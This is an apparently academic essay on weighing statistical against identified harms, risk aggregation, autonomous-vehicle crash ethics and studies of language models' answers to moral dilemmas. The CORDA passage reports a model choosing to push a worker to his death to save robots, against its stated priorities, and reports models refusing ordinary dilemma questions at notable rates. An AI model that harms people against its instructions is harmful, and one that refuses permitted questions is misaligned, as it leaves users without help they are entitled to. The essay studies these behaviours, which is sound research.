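A related difficulty for ex ante reasoning is that, if the risk was acceptable to each child beforehand, it is hard to see what complaint the families have after the children have died. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism gives an unsatisfactory account of what we owe the victims of useful but risky activities.

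### Identified and statistical victims

Ruth is an identified victim, because the official knows who will die without the operation. The people the pollutant will kill are statistical victims. The main objection to ex ante reasoning is that it gives identified victims far too much priority. In one of Francis's cases, a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being picked, so ex ante reasoning seems to favour saving Ted. If the population at risk is large enough, it even favours saving Ted's left hand over a trillion lives.

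Korbinian Rüger also thinks ex ante contractualism has consequences that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) urges them to adopt an ex post approach instead. Johann Frick defends the ex ante view but accepts that it cannot be the whole of morality. He suggests that we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and that these can favour saving the 800. Francis replies that these reasons must still not allow headaches to outweigh a death. If Frick can specify them so that this holds, his account of them would already explain how to combine partial aggregation with risk, and the ex ante part of his theory seems unnecessary.

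The ex ante answer also depends on when the official decides. Suppose she had set her budget a year earlier, when Ruth was healthy and everyone in the region was equally likely to develop her illness. Each person would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of needing the operation and a ten-in-a-million chance of dying from the pollutant, so the clean-up would have offered everyone, including Ruth, better prospects. Someone who reasons ex ante has to explain why Ruth's diagnosis should reverse the decision when it doesn't change the number of deaths at stake.

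### Victims whose fate is already settled

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that it matters why we cannot name the victim. He discusses Michael Otsuka's cases in which a government can avert a disaster only by costing Bob Johnson a leg or by exposing forty million Californians to a tiny risk of death. In the first case, the risk comes from a dust that will kill only the one Californian with a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but that person is certain to die if the dust is released, so Steuwer thinks their claim should not be discounted at all. In the second case, a roulette wheel picks the victim by chance after the government has decided. Nobody is doomed beforehand, so Steuwer would discount every Californian's claim and let the government spare Bob's leg. Otsuka would not, because a real person will die in either case.

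Steuwer defends his distinction with the example of a doctor who must give two unconscious patients the same treatment. She knows that one has disease x and the other disease y, but not which patient has which. The treatment will help one at the other's expense. Steuwer thinks she would be deceiving herself if she ignored this conflict and reasoned that the patients' interests coincide because each has an even chance of either disease.

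We can apply these views to Ruth and the million by changing how the ten expected deaths come about. In the table, we assume partial aggregation, and that a small enough risk of death is irrelevant to a certain death. For the last column, we assume an ex post view that discounts the claim of whoever fares worst by the chance that anyone is harmed.

| How the deaths would come about | Chance that nobody dies | Ex ante, using the official's evidence | Steuwer's view | Ex post |
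|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unknown people have a gene that makes the pollutant fatal | 0 | Save Ruth | Clean up | Clean up |
| Chance picks exactly ten people after the decision | 0 | Save Ruth | Save Ruth | Clean up |
| Chance decides separately for each person | About 1 in 22,000 | Save Ruth | Save Ruth | Clean up |
| Chance decides once, and either everyone dies or nobody does | 99,999 in 100,000 | Save Ruth | Save Ruth | Save Ruth |

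Steuwer uses a case like the one in the last row against the ex post view. Defenders of that view accuse their opponents of neglecting statistical lives, but in this case they neglect ten expected deaths themselves. They could avoid this by treating equal expected losses equally, but then they would be adding up a million tiny claims, which they refuse to do with headaches.

The last row matters for policy because preparing for a rare pandemic or a nuclear war also means spending money on a disaster that will probably never happen. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that scepticism about aggregation conflicts with longtermism, the view that we have compelling reasons to prefer projects that improve the very distant future.

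Steuwer's view would be hard for the official to apply. She may not know whether the pollutant kills people who have a particular gene or kills at random through chance events in cells. On his view, this determines whether she should save one person or about ten, though it doesn't affect how many people die or how badly they suffer.

### Can a small risk count against a certain death?

Francis accepts partial aggregation but rejects both the usual ex ante view and the ex post view. His objection to the ex post view uses a lottery with a hundred million tickets, one of which kills its holder. We can either stop the lottery or prevent ninety-nine million other people from each breaking a finger. If ninety-nine million people have to enter with one ticket each, somebody will almost certainly die, so an ex post theorist stops the lottery and ignores the broken fingers. But if only Bill has to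 enter, with one ticket, we should prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians.

Bill's own risk is the same in both lotteries. On the ex post view, then, the broken fingers become irrelevant only because other people are at risk too. Francis thinks this conflicts with the separateness of persons, since no single person faces anything close to certain death. His own argument runs as follows:

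1. Enough statistical deaths outweigh one certain death, and they do so because the claims of the people at risk are relevant.
2. Whether a person's claim is relevant cannot depend on how many others share it, or on whether they would all be harmed together.
3. So even one person's small risk of death is relevant to another person's certain death.

The second premise matters most. Francis defends it by asking how else we could answer someone who says that a million headaches together make a stronger claim than one death. The natural answer is that we have to assess each claim on its own.

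To accommodate Bill's case, Francis separates three meanings of "strength". A person's expected loss determines how much their claim adds to the total and how far it can make weaker claims irrelevant, but whether their claim stays relevant against a stronger one depends on the worst that could happen to them. Each of the million could die, so their claims count against Ruth's and outweigh it by 1,000 to 100. The official should therefore pay for the clean-up in all four rows of the table. By the same reasoning, he would remove a 1-in-10,000 risk that eight million New Yorkers will all die rather than save 100 Texans from certain death.

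This assumes that we describe the people at risk by name. In the first row, we could instead describe ten of them as "the people with the gene", who face certain death. Francis proposes using descriptions that match what each person believes about her own risk, if she and the decision-maker have the same information. He leaves open what to do when some people know more than others.

The view has the awkward consequence of ranking three options in a circle. Suppose the official could spend the money curing two million headaches, which count as 2,000 in total. None of the million has a strong enough claim to make the headaches irrelevant, so she should cure them and let about ten people die. Yet she should save Ruth rather than cure any number of headaches. The clean-up therefore beats saving Ruth, saving Ruth beats curing the headaches, and curing the headaches beats the clean-up. This is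 much like accepting Norcross's two judgements about risk while rejecting his conclusion that enough headaches are worse than a death. Francis notes that partial aggregation leads to such circles even when no risk is involved.

*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) also uses risk to argue against partial aggregation. Horton thinks it would be bizarre to save an identified life rather than prevent any number of trivial harms, but let trivial harms outweigh statistical deaths. Francis answers with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution caused about 3.3 million deaths in 2015, and if pollution is proportional to spending, making these systems accounts for 100 to 330 deaths a year. It is far from obvious that we should stop making them, but we would feel differently if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

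He is probably right about how most people would react. But people may tolerate the pollution deaths because nobody can trace them to a television screen on a plane, and that is a poor reason to think those deaths matter less.

Steuwer had already objected to the idea that small risks of death are always relevant. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them requires an ambulance journey that puts bystanders at a tiny risk of death. If that risk is relevant to a death, we must save the person who doesn't need the ambulance and may not toss a coin. Anyone who agrees with Kamm that a sore throat should not break a tie between two lives will probably find this unfair too.

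### One risk after another

Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* gives the example of driving to the shops for popcorn and chocolate. The trip seems permissible because the risk of killing a pedestrian is so small. But if enough people make enough trips, someone will certainly be killed, and it would be wrong to let an identified person die so that others could have snacks.

Judging risks one at a time can go wrong. Suppose a health service can either cure 1,000 headaches, which count as 1 in total, or remove one person's 1-in-100,000 risk of death, which counts as 0.001. Curing the headaches seems reasonable. But if the service makes the same choice a million times, with a different person at risk each time, it cures a billion headaches and about ten people die. An ex post theorist who approved each choice would reject the whole series as a single decision.

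Ex ante theorists could accept the whole series, since no single choice exposes anyone to a risk above 1 in 100,000. But if the same person bears the risk each time, her chance of being alive after 500,000 choices is 0.99999^500,000, which is less than 1%. The theorists would then have approved every step towards an outcome they would reject if a single choice led to it.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies to Horton that risk isn't essential to the problem, because exactly similar arguments apply when every outcome is certain. Wu argues that partial aggregation conflicts with some principles about choices made over time, and that we should reject those principles. That may free the theory from contradiction, but it doesn't settle whether the health service should go on curing headaches.

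One answer is to judge the policy instead of each choice, though it isn't always clear how many choices the policy should cover. According to Francis, roughly one in every ten million car trips in the United States results in a fatal injury. At that rate, a driver who makes 50,000 trips in her life has about a 1-in-200 chance of being involved in a fatal accident, while a billion trips across the population lead to about 100 fatal injuries. It seems sensible to consider as many trips as the decision-maker controls. A driver controls only her own, but a government sets the speed limit for everyone, and a manufacturer programs thousands of driverless cars to handle the same small risks in the same way.

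### Probability weighting

The views so far discount harms by their actual probabilities, but people often respond to risks as if the probabilities were different. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, use this to explain why policies with the same expected harm can seem very different. Suppose a policy gives n people probabilities p₁ to pₙ of suffering one unit of harm each. The expected harm is the sum of the probabilities. To find the perceived harm, we first transform each probability with a weighting function w:

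perceived harm = w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ)

The function makes small probabilities larger and large ones smaller. A common choice, from the economist Drazen Prelec, is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), where a is between 0 and 1. The next table uses a = 0.5 and divides one unit of expected harm equally among different numbers of people.

| People at risk | Risk to each | Weighted risk to each | Perceived harm |
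|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.351 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.117 | 11.7 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that with this function, perceived harm is always lowest when two people each bear half the risk. More generally, it is lowest when a limited group bears the risk and almost everyone else is safe. The pattern reverses for benefits, so when there are few prizes and many people, a lottery open to everyone maximises the perceived benefit.

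They argue that some real policies fit these patterns. Some American states used lethal injection machines with two switches and two sets of syringes. A computer chose at random which set to use and then erased the record, so each of the two executioners had a 50% chance of having killed the prisoner. In another example, American men could once be drafted into the military from age 18 to 26, until a new system concentrated the risk on those aged 20, with smaller risks in later years.

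The executioners fit the theory very well, but the military draft has a simpler explanation. A man who knows when he is most likely to be called up can plan his education and career, whether or not he misjudges the probability. Heidari and colleagues offer their examples as suggestive evidence. They don't claim that the examples are typical or that policymakers deliberately use such weights, and they take no position on whether governments should use them.

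Turning this description of people's attitudes into a rule for saving lives would be a mistake. With a = 0.5, a 1-in-100,000 risk has a weight of about 0.034, so the danger to the million people feels like 33,600 deaths, although the expected number is ten. If people instead neglected the risk, as Beckers and colleagues think drivers do, the danger would feel like no deaths, and the official would save Ruth.

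Weighting can also favour a policy that kills more people on average. If two people each face a 55% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 1.1, but weighting lowers this to about 0.92, which makes the policy look better than one that is certain to kill one person. Fear of a risk is also suffering, and an official can reasonably count it, but it should be counted as a separate harm because fear doesn't change a person's chance of dying.

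Beckers and colleagues weight the probability of each possible situation, so their answer depends on how finely the modeller divides the situations. With the same function, a 1% risk of death has a weight of 0.117, but if the modeller splits it into two causes with a 0.5% risk each, the weights add up to 0.200. A decision-maker could make a policy look more harmful just by describing its risks in more detail.

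### A penalty for concentrated harm

Two policies can do the same total harm and still differ in how fairly they distribute it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a new freeway that mainly harms one neighbourhood. The penalty they use to explain why one death seems worse than many headaches also applies here. The modeller lists the protected groups in advance, then chooses the size of the penalty (α) and how far a group's average harm must exceed the population's before the penalty applies (β).

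Suppose 1,000 people live in ten villages of 100, and the government has to build an incinerator at one of two sites. At the first site, it would give everyone a 10% chance of an illness whose harm counts as 1. At the second, it would certainly give the illness to all 100 people in one village and to nobody else. Each village is a listed group, with α = 50 and β = 0.5.

| Site | Total expected harm | Average in the worst-affected village | Average for everyone | Penalty | Score |
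|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk spread evenly | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Harm concentrated on one village | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 150 |

The government chooses the first site, and would still do so if spreading the risk raised the total harm to 149. Whether equality justifies that much extra harm depends on α, and the rule doesn't tell us how to set it. The penalty also starts abruptly. If total harm stays at 100, the penalty is 0 when the village's average is 0.59 and 50 when the average is 0.61. Villagers whom the modeller forgot to list would get no protection.

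If the official's list includes Ruth as a group of one, the clean-up scores 100 + α, because it leaves her to die. Saving Ruth scores 1,000, the expected harm to the million. The penalty changes the decision only if α is above 900, which means the official must treat the unfairness to Ruth as worse than nine deaths.

Weighting the probabilities can cancel the effect of the penalty. With Prelec's function and a = 0.5, a 10% risk has a weight of about 0.219, so the evenly spread risk in the villages scores 219, while the concentrated harm still scores 150. The government would then make everyone in one village ill, unless it raised α above about 119.

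## What do automated systems do when every option harms someone?

The government choosing a site for its incinerator had to decide how heavily to penalise concentrated harm. Makers of driverless cars face similar decisions before the cars reach the road, and they can publish the rule they choose. Language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary language, contain no readable formula for weighing harms, so researchers give them dilemmas and record their answers.

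### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a panel of experts from law, philosophy, engineering and the car industry, along with a bishop. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules, and three of them deal directly with crashes that a car can't avoid:

- Rule 7: protecting human life comes first, so the software must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
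- Rule 8: programmers cannot settle a genuine choice between one life and another in advance in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9: the software must not choose victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

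Even a rule that puts people before property can lead to injuries. Hitting a road tanker damages only property at first, but the oil spill might injure many people. The commission kept the simple rule because it works in most cases and cars could not yet predict such consequences.

Rule 9 is harder to apply, because it seems to allow programmers to count victims while forbidding them to trade one victim for another. The Ethics Commission defends the counting by arguing that, before anyone knows who will be in a crash, programming that minimises injuries may be in everybody's interest, like a vaccination programme. But this holds only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally.

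Suppose a car is about to kill five people and could swerve and kill a sixth instead. If each of the six was equally likely to be the one standing apart, a policy of swerving improves everyone's chance of survival. But a cyclist who always rides alone is safe if the car stays on course and dies if it swerves. So the policy fails the commission's test if some people are usually alone and others usually travel in groups.

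Even if the policy passed, the commission would not let the car kill one person to save five. It considers such a killing always wrong, following a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. It seems hard for a programmer to follow both parts of rule 9, because a general instruction to minimise casualties would make the car swerve. The commission could not agree about cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them. It thought that saving as many as possible might be reasonable in those cases, and called for further study.

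The commission also worried about who makes the decision. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by driving off a cliff. A human driver could choose to give up his life. If a programmer has already made the choice for him, he loses his moral self-determination, even if the programmer chose correctly.

### Sharing out small risks

Automated cars often shift small risks from one person to another, and seldom have to choose between certain deaths. For example, a car that moves half a metre to the left makes a cyclist slightly safer and an oncoming driver slightly less safe. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents software for distributing these risks. The paper follows a European Commission expert group in treating dilemmas as extreme cases of managing risk.

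The software generates many possible paths, estimates every road user's risk on each one, and follows the path with the best score. It repeats the process a moment later. A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm figure comes from American crash records and reflects the chance of a serious injury, given the speeds, masses and angle of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age and gender, and they don't decide whether death is worse than a permanent disability.

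How the harm is divided depends heavily on mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, their formula implies that the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h, so the pedestrian bears almost all the harm.

The cost of a path's risks is:

J = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility discount

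The average risk covers all road users, so minimising it is a form of full aggregation. Inequality is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users. The greatest harm is the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Geisslinger and colleagues call this third term maximin, but it is closer to minimax, because it depends only on the size of the harm. They leave others to set the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the exponent γ, which is at least 1.

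These terms can favour different paths. Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist, with a 1% chance of a collision that would cause her a harm of 0.8. Or it can move towards an oncoming car, with a 2% chance of a collision that would cause its passenger and the other driver a harm of 0.3 each.

| | Pass close to the cyclist | Move towards the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.0027 | 0.0040 |
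| Inequality | 0.0053 | 0.0040 |
| Greatest harm | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total cost, with all weights and γ equal to 1 | 0.808 | 0.308 |

The average risk is lower for passing close to the cyclist, while the other two terms are lower for moving out. With equal weights, the greatest harm determines the choice, because it is the only term that doesn't shrink with the probability of a crash. If the chance of hitting the oncoming car rose to 20%, the weighted total for moving out would still be only 0.38, although the expected harm would be 15 times that of passing close to the cyclist. Raising γ, the exponent on the greatest harm, to 20 would reverse the choice, since 0.8^20 is only about 0.012. The exponent therefore determines how much extra risk other people must bear to spare someone a severe injury.

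Geisslinger and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable risk. The car may not follow a path above this limit if an acceptable one is available, so it might have to wait behind the cyclist instead of overtaking. When no acceptable path exists, the software chooses based only on the risk cost, not comfort or speed. The researchers don't propose a figure for the limit, but they compare it to a speed limit, which also reflects how much danger a society accepts in exchange for mobility.

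The responsibility discount gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves, for example by running into the road illegally. It also slightly discounts the risk to drivers of heavy vehicles, however well they drive, because their vehicles endanger others. The discount never removes a person's claim entirely. But the published formula divides the total risk by the number of road users and doesn't divide the discount. With ten road users and a 20% discount, adding 0.1 to the responsible person's risk raises the average by 0.01 and the discount by 0.02, so the extra danger would count as an improvement on these two terms together. Geisslinger and colleagues say they designed the discount to prevent this, so they presumably meant to divide both. They also concede that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

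They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, giving all the principles equal weight. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, their planner left its own car with about the same risk as the selfish one did, but put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk. In simulated crashes, however, their planner and the selfish one did similar total harm to people outside the car, though there were few crashes to compare. The simulated road users also did not react to the car, so the researchers could not test the responsibility discount.

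The more recent *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimise risk as estimated from any road user's perspective. The car's software can use the car's own plan to estimate risk, but a cyclist has to guess what the car will do. Risk estimated from other people's perspectives generally differed from risk estimated from the car's, and the car drove more cautiously when those people would have found its plans hard to predict. A planner could therefore follow a good rule for distributing risk and still treat people badly because it estimated their risk from the wrong perspective.

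### Agreeing with a survey

If argument can't settle the weights, one option is to ask the public. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants decided which of two groups a driverless car should kill when it had to kill one of them. The groups differed in size, in features such as age, gender, social status and fitness, and in whether they were crossing legally.

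In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 versions of language models dilemmas in which every option harms someone. He measured how much each of nine features changed the chance that a model would spare someone, then calculated the distance between the model's nine numbers and the human averages. Larger models were closer to people, with the distance falling in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A model ten times as large was therefore about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that worked through a problem before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Size explained only about half of the variation in distance, and Takemoto relied on estimates of the size of some commercial models.

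Takemoto describes the closer models as having better moral judgement, but his results show only that they agree more with the survey's participants. He himself says that these dilemmas have no objectively correct answers. Even if millions of people prefer to spare a doctor rather than a homeless man, we would still need an argument to show that a car should act on that preference.

The distance can penalise a model for following a defensible rule. Suppose people's preference for sparing the young scores 0.4. A model that ignored age, as Germany's rule 9 requires of cars, would be at least 0.4 away from them. A model that gave the number of lives 0.3 too little weight but matched people on everything else would count as closer. The measure also treats a disagreement about gender as seriously as an equally large disagreement about how many people die. Surveys are still useful for finding out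 which rules the public would accept, as Kneer and Viehoff argued about health services, but they don't show whether those rules are justified.

### Telling a model what to minimise

A developer might want a model to follow a stated order of priorities instead of the average person's. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models from seven companies could do this. The researchers wrote 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and personal conflicts, and presented each one with and without a list of priorities. One list put minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another put avoiding direct physical harm to humans above minimising the number harmed, so it worked like a constraint. Two more added protecting the agent itself. The score for obeying a list gave each priority more weight than all the lower ones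 combined, much like lexical priority.

All ten models diverted the trolley from five people towards one in more than 90% of runs. When the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of the runs, even when they were instructed to put minimising human harm first. Almost none of the models would throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and most would not kill a healthy patient for his organs.

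The models distinguish the switch from the footbridge, as many people do. This may reflect a constraint against using people as a means. Another possible explanation, offered by Singh and colleagues, is that developers train models to avoid text that resembles harm, and a sentence about pushing a man to his death resembles harm more than one about pulling a lever. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because the more direct killings also sound more violent. A test could separate them by describing a killing that uses the victim as a means in bland language, and a side-effect killing in gruesome language.

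The study also reports that nine of the ten models were deontological by default, because the choices they made without instructions scored highest on a list of rules that put avoiding direct harm first. But Singh and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that scores on different lists are not comparable, since the lists contain different rules and some are easier to satisfy. The footbridge results are better evidence of a deontological default.

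Singh and colleagues call a case uncorrectable when a model chose against the list both before and after it received the instruction. Between 14.0% and 27.4% of cases were uncorrectable, depending on the model. Some of these failures may be desirable. A hospital would not want its software to recommend killing healthy patients because someone had typed in a utilitarian rule, and Singh and colleagues accept that real systems need outside safeguards against such instructions. Other failures can't be defended this way. In one dilemma, Command-R 7B had to prioritise minimising harm to humans over minimising harm to robots. It chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, on the grounds that the robots might later rescue people.

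Refusals make the results harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues treated a refusal as choosing whatever would happen if nobody acted, so a model that declined to discuss the footbridge counted as letting five people die. That makes sense if the model controls the switch, because refusing then has the same effect as doing nothing. But when a person asks a model for advice, a refusal leaves the decision with the person. Nine of the models refused less than 2.6% of the time, so this rule hardly affects their scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 19.0% of all prompts and 28.9% of the medical ones, so its score is a much weaker measure of how it weighs harms.

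The models were small to medium-sized, with up to 26 billion parameters, and Singh and colleagues caution that the most advanced models may behave differently. Some models' training data may also have included famous dilemmas like the trolley case.

### Changing the question

Refusals also help to explain an earlier report that OpenAI's models were becoming more utilitarian. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found that o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated their experiment with four models and varied the wording. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" One variant described the situation in full. In another, the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, and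 a third reversed the order of "Yes" and "No". The next table shows how many times out of 100 each model accepted killing one person to save five in each version.

| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
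| o3-mini (reasons first) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasons first) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time on the original trolley prompt. When Himmelreich described the case or asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, the model approved almost every time. Its low approval rate on the original prompt came from refusals and unclear answers, so that rate is poor evidence of a moral objection to killing one person to save five.

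The footbridge results give the earlier report some support. With Himmelreich's description of the case, 71% and 43% of the two reasoning models' answers approved of pushing, while none of the other two models' answers did. But o3-mini refused to answer the original prompt 86% of the time, and both reasoning models gave more "no" answers than "yes" answers to that prompt.

Himmelreich treats the different versions as equivalent, but "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are different questions. Many philosophers think that a bystander may turn the trolley but has no duty to, so they could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second. The distinction can't explain GPT-4o's change when he described the trolley case, because that prompt still asked what the user should do. GPT-4o-mini's perfect score may reflect a tendency to answer "Yes", since it gave the same answer to a trolley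 prompt in which he had swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 30% of answers on 5 March 2026 and 14% on 14 March, with the same model version and prompt. Himmelreich suspects a change in the filters or other software around the model. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may answer differently. Himmelreich also doubts that approving of the sacrifice makes a model utilitarian, since such answers from people sometimes reflect indifference to the victim rather than equal concern for everyone.

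In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum looked for contradictions in the answers of three small models. In one of their four scenarios, a hospital director can fund either pain relief for ten dying children or screening that would save 50 adults a year. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the style of each of three moral theories, then translated the models' answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. They report contradiction rates of up to 78%.

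The 78% figure comes from one scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia, in which seven of the nine pairs of deontological answers conflicted. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under deontology and 7 of 36 under utilitarianism. Some of these conflicts are doubtful, because the prompts differed in more than wording. In one pair, the first question was whether lying to the mother was right, and the second was whether telling her the truth was. In a scenario about library funding, one prompt included the claim that small rural branches would do the most good, and another included the claim that spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should answer those two prompts differently. The study shows that small models are sensitive to how a question presents a case, but 78% is too high an estimate of how often they contradict themselves.

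### Two patients and one kidney

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, compared how models and people chose between two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. They took the human answers from an earlier study and tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in all.

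People and models gave almost identical average ratings, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5, for how responsible patients with a harmful habit are for their behaviour. But 67.6% of the human participants gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, while reasoning models did so in 9.4% of their answers and other models in 24.7%. In most of their remaining answers, the models chose at random. They also rated deciding by behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

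Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a misalignment with human values, though they do not claim the human majority is right. If both patients would die without the kidney and gain equally from it, their claims are equally strong on Voorhoeve's account, and a lottery gives each a chance without reducing the number of lives saved. The models' answers fit that account better than the majority's do. Someone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their own choices will side with the majority, as Geisslinger and colleagues do when they give less weight to the risks faced by a pedestrian who breaks the rules.

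The models were also more lenient when the patient could not have known the risks. Models without extended reasoning favoured the other patient in 37.4% of answers when the first had known the risks, and in 12.6% when neither he nor most of his community had access to the information. People's answers barely changed. If responsibility matters at all, the models' distinction is reasonable, because it is hard to blame someone for taking a risk he had no way to discover.

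An earlier study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results, because it found that models rarely tossed a coin even when they had the option. Hosseini and colleagues explain that patients in the newer study differed only in the harmful behaviour, which the models would not count. In the earlier study, patients could also differ in age, general health and other respects, so the models had other grounds for choosing.

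The models in that earlier study generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did, but they often disagreed with people about how much it mattered that a patient had children or other dependents. Their choices were also much more uniform. Across 14 pairs of patients, people chose against the majority 17.3% of the time, while the models chose against their own majority 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues see this uniformity as a failure to represent reasonable disagreement. They found that further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people and made them more willing to express indecision.

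The advantage of uniformity is that patients with the same needs get the same answer whoever is on duty. But if many hospitals used the same model, a patient it ranked second would be turned down at all of them, whereas some doctors might have chosen her. A health service could give such patients a chance by holding an explicit lottery, which would be fairer than relying on doctors to disagree.

### From answers to decisions

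In nearly all of these studies, researchers asked a model about an invented case whose consequences were all known. Real doctors work with uncertain diagnoses, can often look for another option, and must follow laws and medical guidelines. A model may also write that it would pull a lever but not pull it when it controls one. Singh and colleagues warn that their text-based results may not carry over to machines that act in the physical world.

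In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) came slightly closer to practice by simulating a hospital in which GPT-4o-mini assessed patients, allocated beds and checked its own decisions. Arslan created 2,304 pairs of patients who had identical medical needs but differed in one irrelevant feature, such as nationality or religion. One model doing all three jobs treated the two patients differently in 6.9% of pairs, compared with 6.1% for a team of nine copies with separate jobs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

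Arslan attributes every unequal outcome to the irrelevant feature. But a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a bed may be free for one patient and taken when the next arrives. He would also need to test identical pairs to know how much of the inequality was due to bias.

His results on checking are clearer. The separate reviewers examined every case of unequal treatment when they had enough time, but only 65.6% when he limited them to one review per turn. They were still about as good at spotting the problem in the cases they examined. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first raised the share they examined to 91.7% without adding reviewers.

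## How can a choice be made when harms cannot be ranked or theories disagree?

Arslan's reviewers had a clear standard, which was that patients with identical medical needs should get the same treatment. It is harder to say what a hospital should do if it can save either one patient's sight or the use of another's hands, but not both.

Three obstacles can make such a choice difficult. The hospital's director may lack facts, such as how likely each operation is to work. She may know all the facts and still find that neither loss is worse and that they are not equally bad. Or she may not know which moral theory to follow. The most familiar obstacle is missing facts. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of deciding whether to pack waterproofs without knowing if it will rain. We can check the forecast and, if we are still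 unsure, weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, but a forecast would not help with the other two obstacles.

### Neither worse nor equally bad

Philosophers often call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual evidence for this is the small-improvement test. Suppose the director thinks neither operation is better than the other, then learns that the hand operation would also cure the patient's mild hay fever. If the operations had been equally good, this small improvement should make her prefer the hand operation. If she still has no preference, they were not equally good.

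The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the argument in general terms:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

Someone who prefers hotter coffee to the original coffee, but not to tea, is in the same position.

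Critics think the test shows less than this. One operation may be better even though the director cannot tell which. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, and these operations may be a borderline case. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the second objection. Ruth Chang offers a third explanation, that the options are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

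The explanation affects what the director should do next. More research might reveal the better operation if she is ignorant, but not if the operations are incommensurable. In that case, she could follow Amartya Sen's suggestion that we may choose any option that is not worse than another. But a series of such choices can leave people worse off. Suppose she funds an eye clinic instead of a hand clinic, and a year later switches to a hand clinic with slightly longer waiting times, since that is not worse than the eye clinic. She now has a worse version of the clinic she first turned down. The philosopher John Broome thinks people may change their minds in this way if they reject the earlier choice, but cannot sensibly endorse both choices at once.

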